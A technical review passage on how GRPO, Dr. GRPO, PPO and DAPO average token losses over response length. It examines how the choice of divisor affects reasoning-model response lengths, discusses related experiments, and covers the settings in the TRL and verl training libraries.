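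Later researchers have tested Dr. GRPO's removal of the division by the standard deviation separately from its other change, mostly to see how it affects performance. *Jointly Reinforcing Diversity and Quality in Language Model Generations* (2025) reports that removing the division makes little difference when rewards are sparse and free of noise, as they are with a reliable answer checker. With the noisy, graded scores of a reward model, removing it improved both the quality and the variety of the outputs. But *Learning to Correct* (2026), on training models that get several attempts at a problem, reports that keeping the division let all three tested methods learn from fewer samples in a maze task with two attempts.

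*Prompt Dominance and Asymmetric Verifier Costs* (2026) comes closest to testing Dr. GRPO's two changes separately. Its experiments train a 1-billion-parameter model for 80 steps on GSM8K, a set of grade-school word problems. One variant only replaces the length divisor with a constant. The next also drops the standard deviation, which gives Dr. GRPO. With two random seeds, Dr. GRPO reached 52.9% and 54.4%, against 52.6% for a single run of standard GRPO. The constant divisor alone did not beat standard GRPO on both seeds.

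These differences are about as large as the difference between seeds, so the experiment can't rank the methods. It also compares final accuracy, but the disputed effect is on length. A convincing test would use the same two steps and track the lengths of right and wrong answers to the same questions.

### Response averaging with the standard deviation left in

A later study, *On the Optimal Reasoning Length for RL-Trained Language Models* (Nohara, Nakamura and Yokota, 2026), varies the length divisor by comparing response averaging with token averaging, and divides advantages by the standard deviation in both cases. Token averaging works like a constant divisor within a group, so this comparison is close to the one missing from the Dr. GRPO paper.

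Nohara and colleagues tracked length bias, which they define as the mean length of right answers minus the mean length of wrong answers, divided by the overall mean length. On Qwen3-1.7B-Base, length bias became strongly negative under response averaging, meaning wrong answers were much longer than right ones. They conclude that training did not suppress long wrong answers enough.

The same pattern appeared with DRPO, a method for controlling response length that also averages over each response's own tokens. This is weaker evidence, because DRPO deliberately gives short correct answers more weight, which could produce the same pattern.

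Training with response averaging was unstable on Qwen3-1.7B-Base but stable on DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B, which had already learned to write long solutions from a stronger reasoning model. Nohara and colleagues attribute the difference to how much the answers to a single question vary in length. The more the lengths vary, the more unequal the weights $1/L$ become. Early in training, the standard deviation of those lengths was 1.10 times their mean on the Qwen3 model and 0.45 times on the distilled one.

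This fits the mechanism, since response averaging and token averaging are identical when all responses in a group have the same length. It also suggests that the effect should be strongest in base models, at least early in training, and weaker in models that already write long solutions to every problem. However, the instability makes the Qwen3 result harder to interpret, because the long wrong answers may be a symptom of the instability rather than a direct result of the smaller penalties.

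In the same study, Nohara and colleagues failed to replicate the shortening effect of Group Filtered Policy Optimization (GFPO), which trains only on the shortest responses in each group. They sampled 16 responses per question and kept the 8 shortest. On both models they tried, responses ended up longer than without the filter. They guess that the filter discards long wrong answers, so the model is never penalized for them, but they did not test this separately. If they are right, GFPO and response averaging lengthen responses for similar reasons, because response averaging weakens those penalties and GFPO removes them.

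### A small increase on GSM8K

Wang, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *R2PO*, report lengths for right and wrong answers separately. Their method, R2PO, adds a small network that makes the training responses more varied and that they discard after training. They compared it with GRPO on the first 100 questions of the GSM8K test set:

| Average length in tokens | GRPO after 100 steps | GRPO late in training | R2PO |
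|---|---|---|---|
| Right answers | 211.61 | 211.95 | 204.12 |
| Wrong answers | 281.22 | 295.28 | 281.59 |

Wang and colleagues label the first column "Base", but it is for a model already trained with GRPO for 100 steps. They used that model as the reference point because the untrained model's output was too irregular for their scoring.

Wrong answers grew by 14 tokens, or 5%, while right answers hardly changed in length. Liu and colleagues predicted this direction, but the evidence is weak. A 3-billion-parameter model that Wang and colleagues trained with GRPO solved 80.7% of GSM8K. At that rate, only about 20 of the 100 questions would get a wrong answer, so a few unusually long responses could produce the whole difference. The model probably also failed on different questions at the two points in training, so the selection problem applies here too.

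R2PO divides by response length in the same way, yet its wrong answers were no longer than those of the early GRPO model. Wang and colleagues infer that better exploration keeps a model from padding its wrong answers. If they are right, the division alone is not enough to make wrong answers longer, and the kind of responses the model trains on also matters.

### Training with and without wrong answers

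Samineni and colleagues removed wrong answers from training instead of changing their weight. Their main length experiment trained Qwen-2.5-1.5B on Countdown, a puzzle in which the player combines three or four numbers by arithmetic to reach a target. They compared GRPO with two versions of a simpler procedure, in which the model generates answers, a checker sorts them into right and wrong, and the model trains directly on the sorted answers. One version only makes right answers more likely, while the other also makes wrong answers less likely.

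Under GRPO, the average wrong answer on the test set first got shorter and then much longer, while right answers grew only slightly. The simpler procedure gave the same pattern when it included wrong answers. When it used only right answers, right and wrong responses stayed at similar lengths throughout. Samineni and colleagues conclude that wrong answers are the main source of the growth in length.

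Selection could explain part of this. The untrained model solved almost no Countdown puzzles. GRPO raised the share solved to 71.4%, the simpler procedure with both right and wrong answers to 65.9%, and the version with only right answers to 53.6%. The two runs with longer wrong answers also left fewer puzzles unsolved, and those puzzles were presumably harder.

It is also unclear whether the simpler procedure divides by length. Samineni and colleagues attribute its longer outputs to division by length, but their formula for the procedure has fixed weights and no such division. If the code followed the formula, something else must have made the wrong answers longer.

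If the program did divide by response length, the procedure had a stronger length incentive than GRPO early in training. It weighted each right answer 0.5 and each wrong one −0.5, which is the same as subtracting a fixed baseline of 0.5 from the reward. The baseline term derived in the previous section pushes toward longer responses, and GRPO's baseline would have been close to zero for a model that solved almost nothing. Either way, Samineni and colleagues never varied the division.

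Mu, Zeng and colleagues (2025) did change the loss in *Dissecting Long Reasoning Models*. The prediction that GRPO lengthens responses when it trains on wrong answers alone comes from an earlier version of this paper, which had a slightly different title. They trained DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B on only the right or only the wrong answers in each batch, after computing the advantages from all the answers. They then tested the models with a limit of 32,768 tokens per response and again with 8,192.

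The model trained on wrong answers lost more accuracy under the tighter limit. Mu and colleagues had taken this as a sign that right answers help a model fit its training data, which also had an 8,192-token limit. But a length bias in GRPO could produce the same result, so they repeated the experiment with Dr. GRPO. The table gives percent accuracy under the loose limit, then under the tight one, with the drop in brackets.

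| Method and training answers | AIME 2024 | AMC 2023 |
|---|---|---|
| GRPO, wrong only | 34.95 → 29.69 (5.26) | 68.77 → 64.01 (4.76) |
| GRPO, right only | 34.01 → 30.26 (3.75) | 69.48 → 67.07 (2.41) |
| Dr. GRPO, wrong only | 33.18 → 28.28 (4.90) | 68.34 → 64.10 (4.24) |
| Dr. GRPO, right only | 33.65 → 29.95 (3.70) | 68.73 → 66.17 (2.56) |

As Mu and colleagues say, the pattern held when Dr. GRPO replaced GRPO. Under GRPO, training on wrong answers lowered scores by an extra 1.5 points on AIME and 2.4 on AMC when the limit was tight. Under Dr. GRPO, it lowered them by an extra 1.2 and 1.7. The extra loss was smaller, but the difference was hardly more than chance could produce. When Mu and colleagues scored another 1.5-billion-parameter model four times in the same way, its average varied by up to 0.8 points on AIME and 0.5 on AMC.

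A model loses accuracy under a tight limit when the limit cuts off answers that would have been right. The table therefore measures only indirectly how often right answers run long, and it doesn't include the lengths of wrong answers. Still, it suggests that a model trained on its failures depends more on long responses, even without GRPO's length division. This limits what can be inferred from experiments that only add or remove wrong answers, like the one on Countdown.

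### Rising length as a sign of reasoning

The Dr. GRPO experiment was part of a wider argument about whether R1-Zero's increasingly long responses showed that it was learning to reflect. During training, the model had begun to stop mid-solution and reconsider, which DeepSeek called an "aha moment".

In February 2025, Liu, Chen and colleagues, who later proposed Dr. GRPO, had already questioned this in *There May Not be Aha Moment in R1-Zero-like Training*. They noted that within days of R1-Zero's release, several projects had reported the same "aha moment" in much smaller models. They suggested that training might not have produced it, because the base models in these projects already used phrases of self-reflection.

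In the March paper, Liu and colleagues gave 500 MATH questions to DeepSeek-V3-Base, the model from which DeepSeek had trained R1-Zero, and found that it too already wrote things like "wait" and "Aha!" in its solutions. R1-Zero did so more often. To see whether this helped, they took questions on which R1-Zero sometimes reflected, sampled 100 responses to each, and compared the responses with and without reflection. In nearly half of the cases, the reflective responses were no more accurate. They add that reflection might still help a model explore during training, which this test would not detect.

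Their paper also gives answer lengths for the two DeepSeek models, and these fit the length-bias explanation less well. Right answers grew from an average of 621 characters in the base model to 4,965 in R1-Zero, and wrong answers from 1,039 to 8,206. Both grew about eightfold, so wrong answers were about 1.7 times as long as right ones both before and after training. Liu and colleagues suggest that wrong answers are longer because they come from harder questions.

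If the division had directly caused most of R1-Zero's growth in length, wrong answers should have grown more than right ones, because the division favors short right answers. Right answers grew eightfold in length, which needs another cause unless the tendency to write more spread from wrong answers to right ones. The averages leave out responses that hit the token limit, so they may miss some of the longest wrong answers. But they support only Liu and colleagues' cautious claim that the bias may have contributed to the growth. Samineni and colleagues make the stronger claim that the training setup is the primary driver of longer responses. Their Countdown runs fit that claim better than R1-Zero does, because right answers hardly grew in those runs.

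Replications of R1-Zero have not settled whether response length grows with reasoning ability. Interconnects' *Recent reasoning research* singles out Open-Reasoner-Zero as the first thorough replication with a substantial increase in response length. It used PPO, whose objective does not divide by length, but Liu and colleagues found that its code does, so the increase is not independent evidence that length grows with reasoning ability.

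Whether responses get longer or shorter during training can also depend on the batch size and the number of updates per batch. In preliminary runs on Qwen3-1.7B-Base, Nohara and colleagues at first generated responses to 512 questions at a time and then made many small updates on them. Responses got shorter and accuracy fell. When they made only one update per batch, on 64 questions, responses grew steadily and accuracy held up. The reward and the difficulty of the questions were the same in both setups.

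A model can also improve while its responses get shorter. *Learning to Correct* reports that average response length fell during training on both MATH and the maze task, so longer responses can't explain the gains.

Nohara and colleagues tested more directly whether longer responses are better by training many models with different length penalties. Accuracy usually rose with average length up to a point and then leveled off or fell. On AIME 2024, the best version of Qwen3-4B-Base scored 24.7% with responses of about 6,600 tokens. With token averaging and no length penalty, the same model wrote more than 12,000 tokens per response and scored 19.5%. Responses can thus grow longer than is useful even when the loss does not divide by each response's own length.

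The extra tokens had some benefit. Nohara and colleagues sampled many answers to each question and found that the most common answer was correct on more questions in the models with longer responses, even where average accuracy had stopped rising. The individual answers had become more scattered, so a single response was less likely to match the most common one.

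## The same division in PPO code and current training libraries

Open-Reasoner-Zero was not the only project whose PPO code divided the loss by response length. Liu and colleagues checked five open-source PPO implementations in March 2025 and found the division in all of them. Three were general-purpose libraries for training language models: TRL, OpenRLHF and verl. The other two, SimpleRL-Zero and Open-Reasoner-Zero, were attempts to reproduce R1-Zero. As Liu and colleagues write it, PPO's objective has no such division:

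$$\mathcal{J}_{\text{PPO}}(\theta)=\mathbb{E}\left[\sum_{t=1}^{L}\min\Big(\rho_tA_t,\ \text{clip}(\rho_t,\,1-\varepsilon,\,1+\varepsilon)\,A_t\Big)\right]$$

The terms are the same as GRPO's, except that each token has its own advantage $A_t$, which comes from the critic. The formula sums these terms without dividing the total.

### A mean where the formula has a sum

A training program stores the token losses in a table with one row per response. It pads the shorter rows with dummy entries so that all rows have the same width, and a second table, the mask, holds a 1 for each real token and a 0 for each dummy. The usual code and the corrected code differ in one denominator:

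```python
# usual code: masked mean
per_response = (token_loss * mask).sum(axis=1) / mask.sum(axis=1)

# corrected code: masked sum over a constant
per_response = (token_loss * mask).sum(axis=1) / MAX_TOKENS

loss = per_response.mean()
```

In the first version, `mask.sum(axis=1)` counts the real tokens in each row, which is the response's length. In the second, `MAX_TOKENS` is the token budget and stays constant during training. Dr. GRPO makes the same replacement.

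The mean in the last line is harmless because it runs over responses. Lambert's minimal policy gradient code also ends in a mean, but it first sums the log-probabilities within each response.

Liu and colleagues suspect that the habit came from pretraining, the stage in which a model learns to predict text. Pretraining programs pack text into contexts of a fixed length, so taking the mean over a context always divides by the same number. It also keeps the arithmetic numerically stable. In reinforcement learning, the same operation divides by a number that varies from response to response. Liu and colleagues establish that the mismatch is older than GRPO, so the factor $1/L$ in GRPO's objective may be an existing coding habit written into the formula.

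SimpleRL-Zero also saw responses grow under PPO, but because its code contained the division, it is no more of an independent test than Open-Reasoner-Zero.

### PPO on problems the model always fails

PPO can also lengthen responses through its critic. Fatemi and colleagues trained DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B with PPO on four OlympiadBench problems that it never solved, even with extensive sampling. Every response received a reward of −0.5. Responses still grew longer, within a 20,000-token limit, and the loss fell as they grew.

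This correlation is weaker evidence than Fatemi and colleagues suggest. They take it as direct evidence that minimizing the loss drives response length, but in their own formula a longer response has a smaller average loss whatever made it longer. The constant reward is better evidence. Since every response received the same reward, the growth in length probably came from how the program turned rewards into updates.

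Their derivation starts from the critic's predictions. Let $V_t$ be the reward that the critic predicts just before token $t$, and $r$ the reward that the response finally gets. Each token brings a surprise: $\delta_t=V_{t+1}-V_t$ for every token except the last, and $\delta_L=r-V_L$ for the last one. PPO programs usually compute advantages by generalized advantage estimation, which adds up the surprises from token $t$ onward:

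$$A_t=\sum_{k=t}^{L}\lambda^{k-t}\,\delta_k$$

The setting $\lambda$, often 0.95, discounts surprises that come long after the token. If the critic's prediction hardly moves until the end, only the final surprise matters, and $A_t\approx\lambda^{L-t}\delta_L$. The last token then gets the whole surprise, and a token 100 places earlier gets 0.6% of it. Over a long response these advantages add up to about $\delta_L/(1-\lambda)$, which is $20\,\delta_L$ at $\lambda=0.95$, regardless of length. Dividing by length gives the average loss:

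$$-\frac{\delta_L}{L\,(1-\lambda)}$$

If the reward is 0.2 lower than the critic predicted, the average loss is 0.004 for a response of 1,000 tokens and 0.0004 for one of 10,000. If the reward is higher than predicted, the loss is negative, and the shorter response has the lower loss. Fatemi and colleagues conclude that PPO favors long responses when rewards are negative and short ones when they are positive.

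The effect depends heavily on two assumptions, one of which is that the critic's final prediction error (the reward minus its prediction) has the same sign as the reward. If the critic had learned to predict −0.5 on these four problems, its error would be zero and the effect would vanish. Fatemi and colleagues argue that this doesn't happen, because a penalty on changing the critic too fast keeps its predictions between zero and the true value.

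The other assumption is that earlier surprises are negligible. If the prediction can move by up to $\epsilon$ per token, the neglected part of the average loss can reach $\epsilon/(1-\lambda)$, and this bound does not shrink as the response gets longer. The final surprise is certain to dominate only if it is larger than $\epsilon L$. For a final surprise of 0.2 and 10,000 tokens, the critic's prediction would have to move by less than 0.00002 per token. The theorem does not guarantee that the final surprise dominates for much noisier critics, but it may well do so because real fluctuations partly cancel.

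### Length division or discounting?

The theorem appears to imply that PPO's length effect requires both dividing by length and discounting with $\lambda<1$. With $\lambda=1$, the advantages sum to $L\,\delta_L$, so their average is $\delta_L$ at every length. Without the division, their sum at $\lambda=0.95$ is about $20\,\delta_L$ at every length.

These are values of the loss, though, and training follows its gradient. The gradient gives a different answer, as a tiny example shows. Take again a policy whose responses all fail and have either one token or two, with probability $q$ of two. Let the critic predict the same reward throughout, and let that prediction be too high, so that $\delta_L$ is negative. The expected update is then a multiple of $|\delta_L|\,\nabla_\theta q$, where a positive multiple makes the longer failure more common:

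| Loss | $\lambda=1$ | $\lambda=0.95$ |
|---|---|---|
| Sum over tokens | 0 | 0.05 |
| Divided by response length | 0.5 | 0.525 |

Either cause alone is enough to lengthen failed responses. Discounting does so because the decision to stop receives the full penalty, while the decision to continue receives a penalty discounted over the remaining tokens.

In long responses, discounting influences when to stop far more than the division does. If a policy is about to give a wrong answer at 5,000 tokens and could write 100 more tokens first, the division would reduce the penalty on that decision by 2%, and discounting at 0.95 would reduce it by more than 99%. If the OlympiadBench run used the customary value of $\lambda$, discounting was probably the main cause of the growth, and a constant divisor would not have prevented it. Repeating the run with a constant divisor would test this. Setting $\lambda=1$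 as well would remove the incentive, but Fatemi and colleagues advise against it because the critic's errors then enter the loss in proportion to response length, and training becomes slower or unstable.

When every response in a group fails, this mechanism still works, but GRPO's has no effect. When Fatemi and colleagues ran GRPO on such problems, responses shrank to fewer than 80 tokens.

On problems that the model sometimes solved, responses got shorter under both methods. Fatemi and colleagues trained on three sets of four AIME 2024 problems, with average solve rates of 37.5%, 25% and 16%. In every set, response length fell as accuracy rose. They then trained two distilled reasoning models with PPO on only eight MATH problems. Average response length across four benchmarks fell from 6,848 to 3,119 tokens for the 1.5-billion-parameter model and from 5,249 to 3,149 for the 7-billion-parameter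 model.

Average accuracy rose slightly in both models, but the whole gain came from MMLU-STEM, a set of multiple-choice science questions. Accuracy fell by 1.2 to 3.2 points on the three mathematics benchmarks. Fatemi and colleagues chose which training checkpoints to report partly because their responses were short. The shorter responses are consistent with their account of positive rewards, but an unbiased policy gradient would also shorten responses if short answers to these problems were more often right.

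### Options and defaults in 2026

Neither TRL nor verl now uses response averaging by default. The table matches their setting names to the averaging rules. The TRL column covers its GRPO trainer, as Hugging Face's *GRPO Trainer* described it in June 2026, and the verl column follows verl's July 2026 source code.

| Rule | TRL | verl |
|---|---|---|
| Response averaging | `grpo` | `seq-mean-token-mean` |
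| Token averaging over the whole batch | `dapo` (default) | `token-mean` (default) |
| Token averaging over the local batch | `bnpo` | none |
| Constant divisor | `dr_grpo` | `seq-mean-token-sum-norm` |
| Sum, with no length divisor | none | `seq-mean-token-sum` |

By late April 2025, soon after Liu and colleagues' paper, Hugging Face's *TRL documentation* had a section on alternative loss formulas. By version 0.22.1, Hugging Face had dropped the division by response length from its main statement of the GRPO loss, citing Liu and colleagues' paper as the reason. On the June 2026 page, Hugging Face advises against the `grpo` option because of its length bias. The option remains available for replication, and the recipe for the original GRPO method in Hugging Face's *Paper Index* still used it in August 2026.

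The `dr_grpo` option in TRL makes only one of Dr. GRPO's two changes. It changes the divisor to the maximum response length, but division by the group's standard deviation is controlled by a separate setting, `scale_rewards`, which is on by default. Users who want the published method must also turn that setting off. The Dr. GRPO paper doesn't test the two changes separately, but TRL users can now do so with these two settings and no new code.

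Other options can also reintroduce response averaging. One is SAPO in TRL, a method from Alibaba's Qwen team that replaces clipping with a smooth reduction in a token's weight. Hugging Face's formula for SAPO has the same $1/L$ factor as the original GRPO, but without the warning attached to `grpo`.

The default in verl is `token-mean`, according to both its code and the settings table in *训练配置参数与指标说明*, a Chinese-language guide to its training options. verl's *Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO)* warns that the original response averaging may be unstable with long chains of reasoning, and says that all of the library's GRPO example scripts use `token-mean` instead.

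Unless the user sets a value for verl's constant divisor, the program divides by the width of the padded table. If responses are padded only to the length of the longest one in the batch, that width changes from batch to batch, and so does the divisor. verl's *Trainer Interface* therefore recommends setting a fixed value.

`seq-mean-token-sum` omits the length divisor, which gives a gradient in the same direction as a constant divisor would, but much larger. Fatemi and colleagues estimate that removing the length from GRPO's denominator multiplies the loss by roughly 1,000 to 30,000, so a user may have to adjust other settings that depend on the scale of the loss.

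The finding for OpenRLHF comes from Liu and colleagues' inspection of its PPO code in March 2025. It is weak evidence of what a current version does, given how much the other two libraries have changed.

### How splitting a batch changes the divisor

A program set to average the loss over tokens can still divide by something other than the total number of tokens in the batch. A batch of long responses rarely fits into one processor's memory, so the program spreads it over several devices. Each device may split its share into micro-batches and accumulate their gradients before each model update. If the code takes a mean within each micro-batch and then averages those means, a token's weight depends on which other responses share its micro-batch.

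NVIDIA's guide to its training library, *Loss functions in NeMo RL*, has an example with two micro-batches of 10 and 6 tokens. The correct divisor for both is the total, 16, which gives every token a weight of 1/16. Averaging the two micro-batch means would instead give each token a weight of 1/20 in the first micro-batch and 1/12 in the second.

In reinforcement learning, this can bring the length incentive back. The next table uses the earlier group, with right answers of 200 and 400 tokens and wrong answers of 200 and 800. It shows the weight of each token when a program takes a mean in each micro-batch and then averages those means.

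| Micro-batches | Right, 200 | Right, 400 | Wrong, 200 | Wrong, 800 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All four together | +0.00031 | +0.00031 | −0.00031 | −0.00031 |
| Right pair, wrong pair | +0.00042 | +0.00042 | −0.00025 | −0.00025 |
| Short pair, long pair | +0.00063 | +0.00021 | −0.00063 | −0.00021 |
| One response in each | +0.00063 | +0.00031 | −0.00063 | −0.00016 |

With one response per micro-batch, the result is exactly response averaging, and a token in the short wrong answer gets four times the penalty of a token in the long one. Grouping responses of similar length, which saves padding, brings back most of the effect, with a ratio of three to one. In the second row, tokens in the two wrong answers get equal weight, but tokens in the right answers get more because their micro-batch contains fewer tokens.

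TRL's `bnpo` option behaves this way by design. Hugging Face cautions that its results may vary slightly with the local batch size, even when the overall batch size is fixed, and that with one response per device it is equivalent to the original GRPO loss. The variation may be more than slight when response lengths differ by a factor of four. Long reasoning traces are also the most likely to limit users to one response per device.

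The remedy is to count the tokens in the whole batch before computing any loss. TRL's `dapo` option divides by this count. verl's averaging function takes the count as an input and raises an error if it is missing when several devices are in use. The function also multiplies each device's loss by the number of devices, to offset the averaging of gradients across them.

On a single device there is no such safeguard. If the caller omits the count, the function uses the number of tokens in the micro-batch it receives. An older, deprecated PPO loss function in the same verl file calls it without the count, while the replacement passes the global figures. Two programs that both use `token-mean` can therefore weight the same responses differently.

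Response averaging and a constant divisor are less sensitive to how a batch is split into micro-batches, because neither divisor depends on the other responses. Both still require the total number of responses across micro-batches, since otherwise a response in a small micro-batch would count for more than one in a large micro-batch.

The same ambiguity affects the original finding about PPO code. A masked mean can be taken over each row of the table separately, as in the code above, or over all rows at once, which is token averaging within a micro-batch. Liu and colleagues mark all five implementations as biased without separating the two cases. In the second case, the strength of the bias would depend on how many responses the user put in each micro-batch.

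## DAPO and averaging over all tokens in the group

DAPO (Decoupled Clip and Dynamic Sampling Policy Optimization) uses token averaging, which is now the default in TRL and verl. ByteDance and Tsinghua University released DAPO in March 2025, the same month as the Dr. GRPO paper. Both teams objected to GRPO's division by response length, but DAPO's divisor, unlike the constant in Dr. GRPO, changes with the length of every response in the group.

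### Why DAPO changed the average

In *DAPO*, Yu, Zhang and colleagues (2025) first trained the base model Qwen2.5-32B with GRPO. It reached 30% on AIME 2024, below the 47% that DeepSeek had reported after training the same model.

DAPO gives two reasons for dropping response averaging. In a good long solution, each token gets only a small boost, so the model learns little from the reasoning in it. In a bad long response, which often contains gibberish or repeated words, each token gets only a small penalty, so training doesn't suppress the gibberish. DAPO reports that response averaging led to an unhealthy rise in response length and entropy, a measure of how evenly the model spreads its probability over possible next tokens.

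Giving more weight to long right answers should lengthen responses, while giving more weight to long wrong answers should shorten them. So DAPO's two reasons don't predict whether token averaging makes responses longer or shorter overall. That depends on which kind of long response is more common.

Yu and colleagues added their changes one at a time and tested each version on AIME 2024:

| Training recipe | Accuracy (%) |
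|---|---|
| GRPO | 30 |
| + leaving truncated responses out of the loss | 36 |
| + higher upper clipping limit | 38 |
| + penalty for overlong responses | 41 |
| + token averaging | 42 |
| + dynamic sampling | 50 |

Dynamic sampling, which replaces prompts whose responses are all right or all wrong, added eight points, and token averaging added one. Each score averages 32 attempts at 30 problems, so one point is about ten of the 960 answers. Random sampling of answers alone could give each score a standard error of up to 1.6 points. Yu and colleagues acknowledge that token averaging brought less improvement, but say they value it for more stable training and healthier growth in response length.

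DAPO switched to token averaging after adding a length penalty to the reward, which starts at 16,384 tokens and grows to a full point at 20,480. Overlong failures were therefore already penalized, so there was less for token averaging to fix. A run that changed only the averaging rule in plain GRPO might have shown a larger effect.

### What happens when one failure grows

In the earlier four-response example, the right answers had 200 and 400 tokens and the wrong ones had 200 and 800. Token averaging gave every token a weight of magnitude 0.0003125. If the 800-token wrong answer grows to 3,200 tokens, the group has 4,000 tokens instead of 1,600, and the magnitude of every token's weight falls to 0.000125. The wrong answers' share of the total weight rises from 62.5% to 85%.

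The tokens in the other three responses lose weight because DAPO divides by the number of tokens in the group. With a constant divisor, they would keep the weight they had. The wrong answers' share would still rise to 85%, because both rules weight all tokens in this group equally and most of the tokens are now in wrong answers.

Yu and colleagues say that token averaging promotes or suppresses a pattern equally, regardless of the length of the response that contains it. This is true within a group if the advantages have the same size. It is not true across groups, and this leaves a length incentive in DAPO. Hold the other three responses fixed, with their 800 tokens in total. By the same identity as before, a wrong answer of $L$ tokens has an effective score of

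$$-\frac{0.5}{800+L}$$

This score rises from −0.0003125 at 800 tokens to −0.000125 at 3,200, so the longer failure still scores better. Under response averaging, the score would be $-0.5/(4L)$, rising from about −0.00016 to −0.00004. In this group, the added length raises the score more under token averaging than under response averaging, because a single response supplies most of the divisor.

The incentive is usually much weaker than under response averaging. For a response of average length in a group of $G$, adding one token has only $1/G$ of the benefit. Counting tokens over more responses weakens the incentive further. Yu and colleagues updated the model on 512 responses at a time. If those averaged 400 tokens, 2,400 extra tokens in one response would change a divisor shared by all 512 by about 1%. By default, verl counts tokens over the whole batch, so the remaining length incentive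 is probably negligible.

### Balanced Aggregation

*Balanced Aggregation* concentrates on the other effect, the growing share of wrong answers. Its argument starts by splitting the update into right and wrong answers. Let $\bar L_+$ and $\bar L_-$ be their mean lengths, $\bar L$ the mean length of the whole group, and $g_+$ and $g_-$ the average gradient of a right and a wrong token, before any weighting. With 0/1 rewards and division by the standard deviation $\sigma$, token averaging gives

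$$\frac{\sigma}{\bar L}\left(\bar L_+\,g_+-\bar L_-\,g_-\right)$$

The side with longer responses, whether its advantages are positive or negative, gets more weight. *Balanced Aggregation* calls this sign-length coupling, because the sign of the advantage becomes tied to length. In the four-response group, the positive and negative coefficients are in the ratio 300 to 500. After the failed response gets longer, the ratio is 300 to 1,700.

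Response averaging has no such coupling, but only because it gives every response the same total weight, however long it is. The proposed compromise averages over all tokens in the right answers, averages separately over all tokens in the wrong answers, and combines the two results in proportion to the number of responses on each side:

$$\frac{k}{G}\cdot\frac{1}{N_+}\sum_{\text{right}}\ell_{i,t}+\frac{G-k}{G}\cdot\frac{1}{N_-}\sum_{\text{wrong}}\ell_{i,t}$$

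Here $k$ is the number of right answers, and $N_+$ and $N_-$ are the numbers of tokens in right and wrong answers. The table compares the size of each weight under this rule, labeled balanced averaging, and the others as the wrong answer grows from 800 to 3,200 tokens. The constant divisor is 3,200.

| Rule | Token in the long wrong answer | Token in the 400-token right answer | Wrong answers' share of weight |
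|---|---|---|---|
| Response averaging | 0.000156 → 0.000039 | 0.000313 → 0.000313 | 50% → 50% |
| Token averaging | 0.000313 → 0.000125 | 0.000313 → 0.000125 | 62.5% → 85% |
| Constant divisor | 0.000039 → 0.000039 | 0.000039 → 0.000039 | 62.5% → 85% |
| Balanced averaging | 0.000250 → 0.000074 | 0.000417 → 0.000417 | 50% → 50% |

Balanced averaging protects the right answers from dilution, but it also restores part of the incentive that Dr. GRPO removes. The longer a wrong answer is, the smaller the penalty on each of its tokens, because its length counts toward the divisor $N_-$. If a group has only one wrong answer, $N_-$ is that answer's length, and the rule treats it exactly as response averaging does. With several wrong answers of similar length, the incentive to lengthen each one is weaker by a factor equal to their number.

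#### Results on two models

*Balanced Aggregation* changes only the averaging rule between experiments. It trains Qwen2.5-Math-7B and Qwen3-1.7B for 500 steps on two sets of mathematics problems, DAPO-17k and Polaris, with 16 responses per prompt. The table gives average accuracy over five mathematics benchmarks and one coding benchmark, first at its peak during training and then at the last step.

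| Training set and model | Response averaging | Token averaging | Balanced averaging |
|---|---|---|---|
| DAPO-17k, 7B | 35.78 / 34.46 | 35.95 / 33.64 | 36.34 / 34.24 |
| DAPO-17k, 1.7B | 49.47 / 44.81 | 48.76 / 43.60 | 49.28 / 46.95 |
| Polaris, 7B | 34.05 / 31.72 | 35.39 / 32.92 | 34.23 / 33.19 |
| Polaris, 1.7B | 48.12 / 46.14 | 48.42 / 43.49 | 48.79 / 46.40 |

*Balanced Aggregation* overstates the improvement by calling it consistent. Balanced averaging had the highest peak accuracy in two of the four settings and the highest final accuracy in three. Averaged over the settings, peak accuracy is nearly the same for all three methods, between 41.9% and 42.2%. Final accuracy differs more, at 40.2% for balanced averaging, 39.3% for response averaging and 38.4% for token averaging. So the evidence favors balanced averaging mainly for limiting the drop in accuracy late in training.

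*Balanced Aggregation* also reports that token averaging works better on the 7B model and response averaging on the 1.7B model, which holds in six of the eight comparisons in the table. The paper proposes that response averaging does worse on the 7B model because response lengths vary more there, and that token averaging does worse on the 1.7B model because right and wrong responses differ more in length. Comparing two models is a weak test of this explanation, since they also differ in size, earlier training and token limit. But Nohara and colleagues had found response averaging unstable on the model whose response lengths varied more, which fits the first half of the explanation.

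*Balanced Aggregation* also reports that on the 7B model, the loss drifted far above zero under token averaging and stayed near zero under the other two rules. The drift follows from the formula for the loss, which under token averaging is $-\sum_i A_iL_i/\sum_i L_i$ when all probability ratios are 1. With plain advantages, this is 0.125 in the four-response group and 0.35 after the failure grows. Under response averaging, the loss is always zero because the advantages sum to zero. The drift therefore shows that wrong answers were longer than right ones. The paper takes it as confirmation that sign-length coupling skews the gradient, but the value of a loss is weak evidence of whether its gradient points the right way. A constant divisor would produce the same kind of drift, and its gradient is correct on average.

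#### Does the imbalance lengthen responses?

*QLPO* (2026), which introduces a method for choosing which responses to train on, warns that token averaging can make responses longer because of the weight it gives wrong answers. It argues that if the average advantage per token, $\sum_i A_iL_i/\sum_i L_i$, is negative among short responses, the update makes them less likely and longer responses become more common.

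*Cliff* draws the opposite conclusion from the same numerator: when the sum is negative, training shortens responses.

The disagreement comes from which responses are in the group. *QLPO*'s argument concerns GFPO, which trains only on the shortest responses. When the update penalizes short failures, the long failures that GFPO discarded can gain probability. In an ordinary group, the long failures are included, so they lose probability too. *QLPO* reports that in its own runs GFPO drifted toward longer responses, as Nohara and colleagues had found. This is evidence about GFPO's filter more than about token averaging.

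### Two meanings of "bias"

Liu and colleagues call response averaging biased, while *Balanced Aggregation* uses the word in a different sense and applies it to both response averaging and token averaging.

Liu and colleagues call a rule biased if its average update differs in direction from the true policy gradient. More data can't remove this error.

*Balanced Aggregation* also calls a rule biased if some responses influence the update more than others because of their length. Such a rule can still be correct on average. With a constant divisor, for example, a 3,200-token failure has 16 times the total weight of a 200-token one, as the policy gradient requires. But in any single batch, the longer failure can dominate the update, and the model then learns whatever is peculiar to that response.

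No weight based on length alone can avoid both problems. Suppose a rule multiplies each token's gradient by $A\,w(L)$, where $A$ is the response's advantage and $w$ is any positive function of its length $L$.

Equal influence means that two responses with equal advantages have the same total weight. A response of $L$ tokens has total weight $L\,w(L)$, which is the same for every length only if $w(L)$ is proportional to $1/L$.

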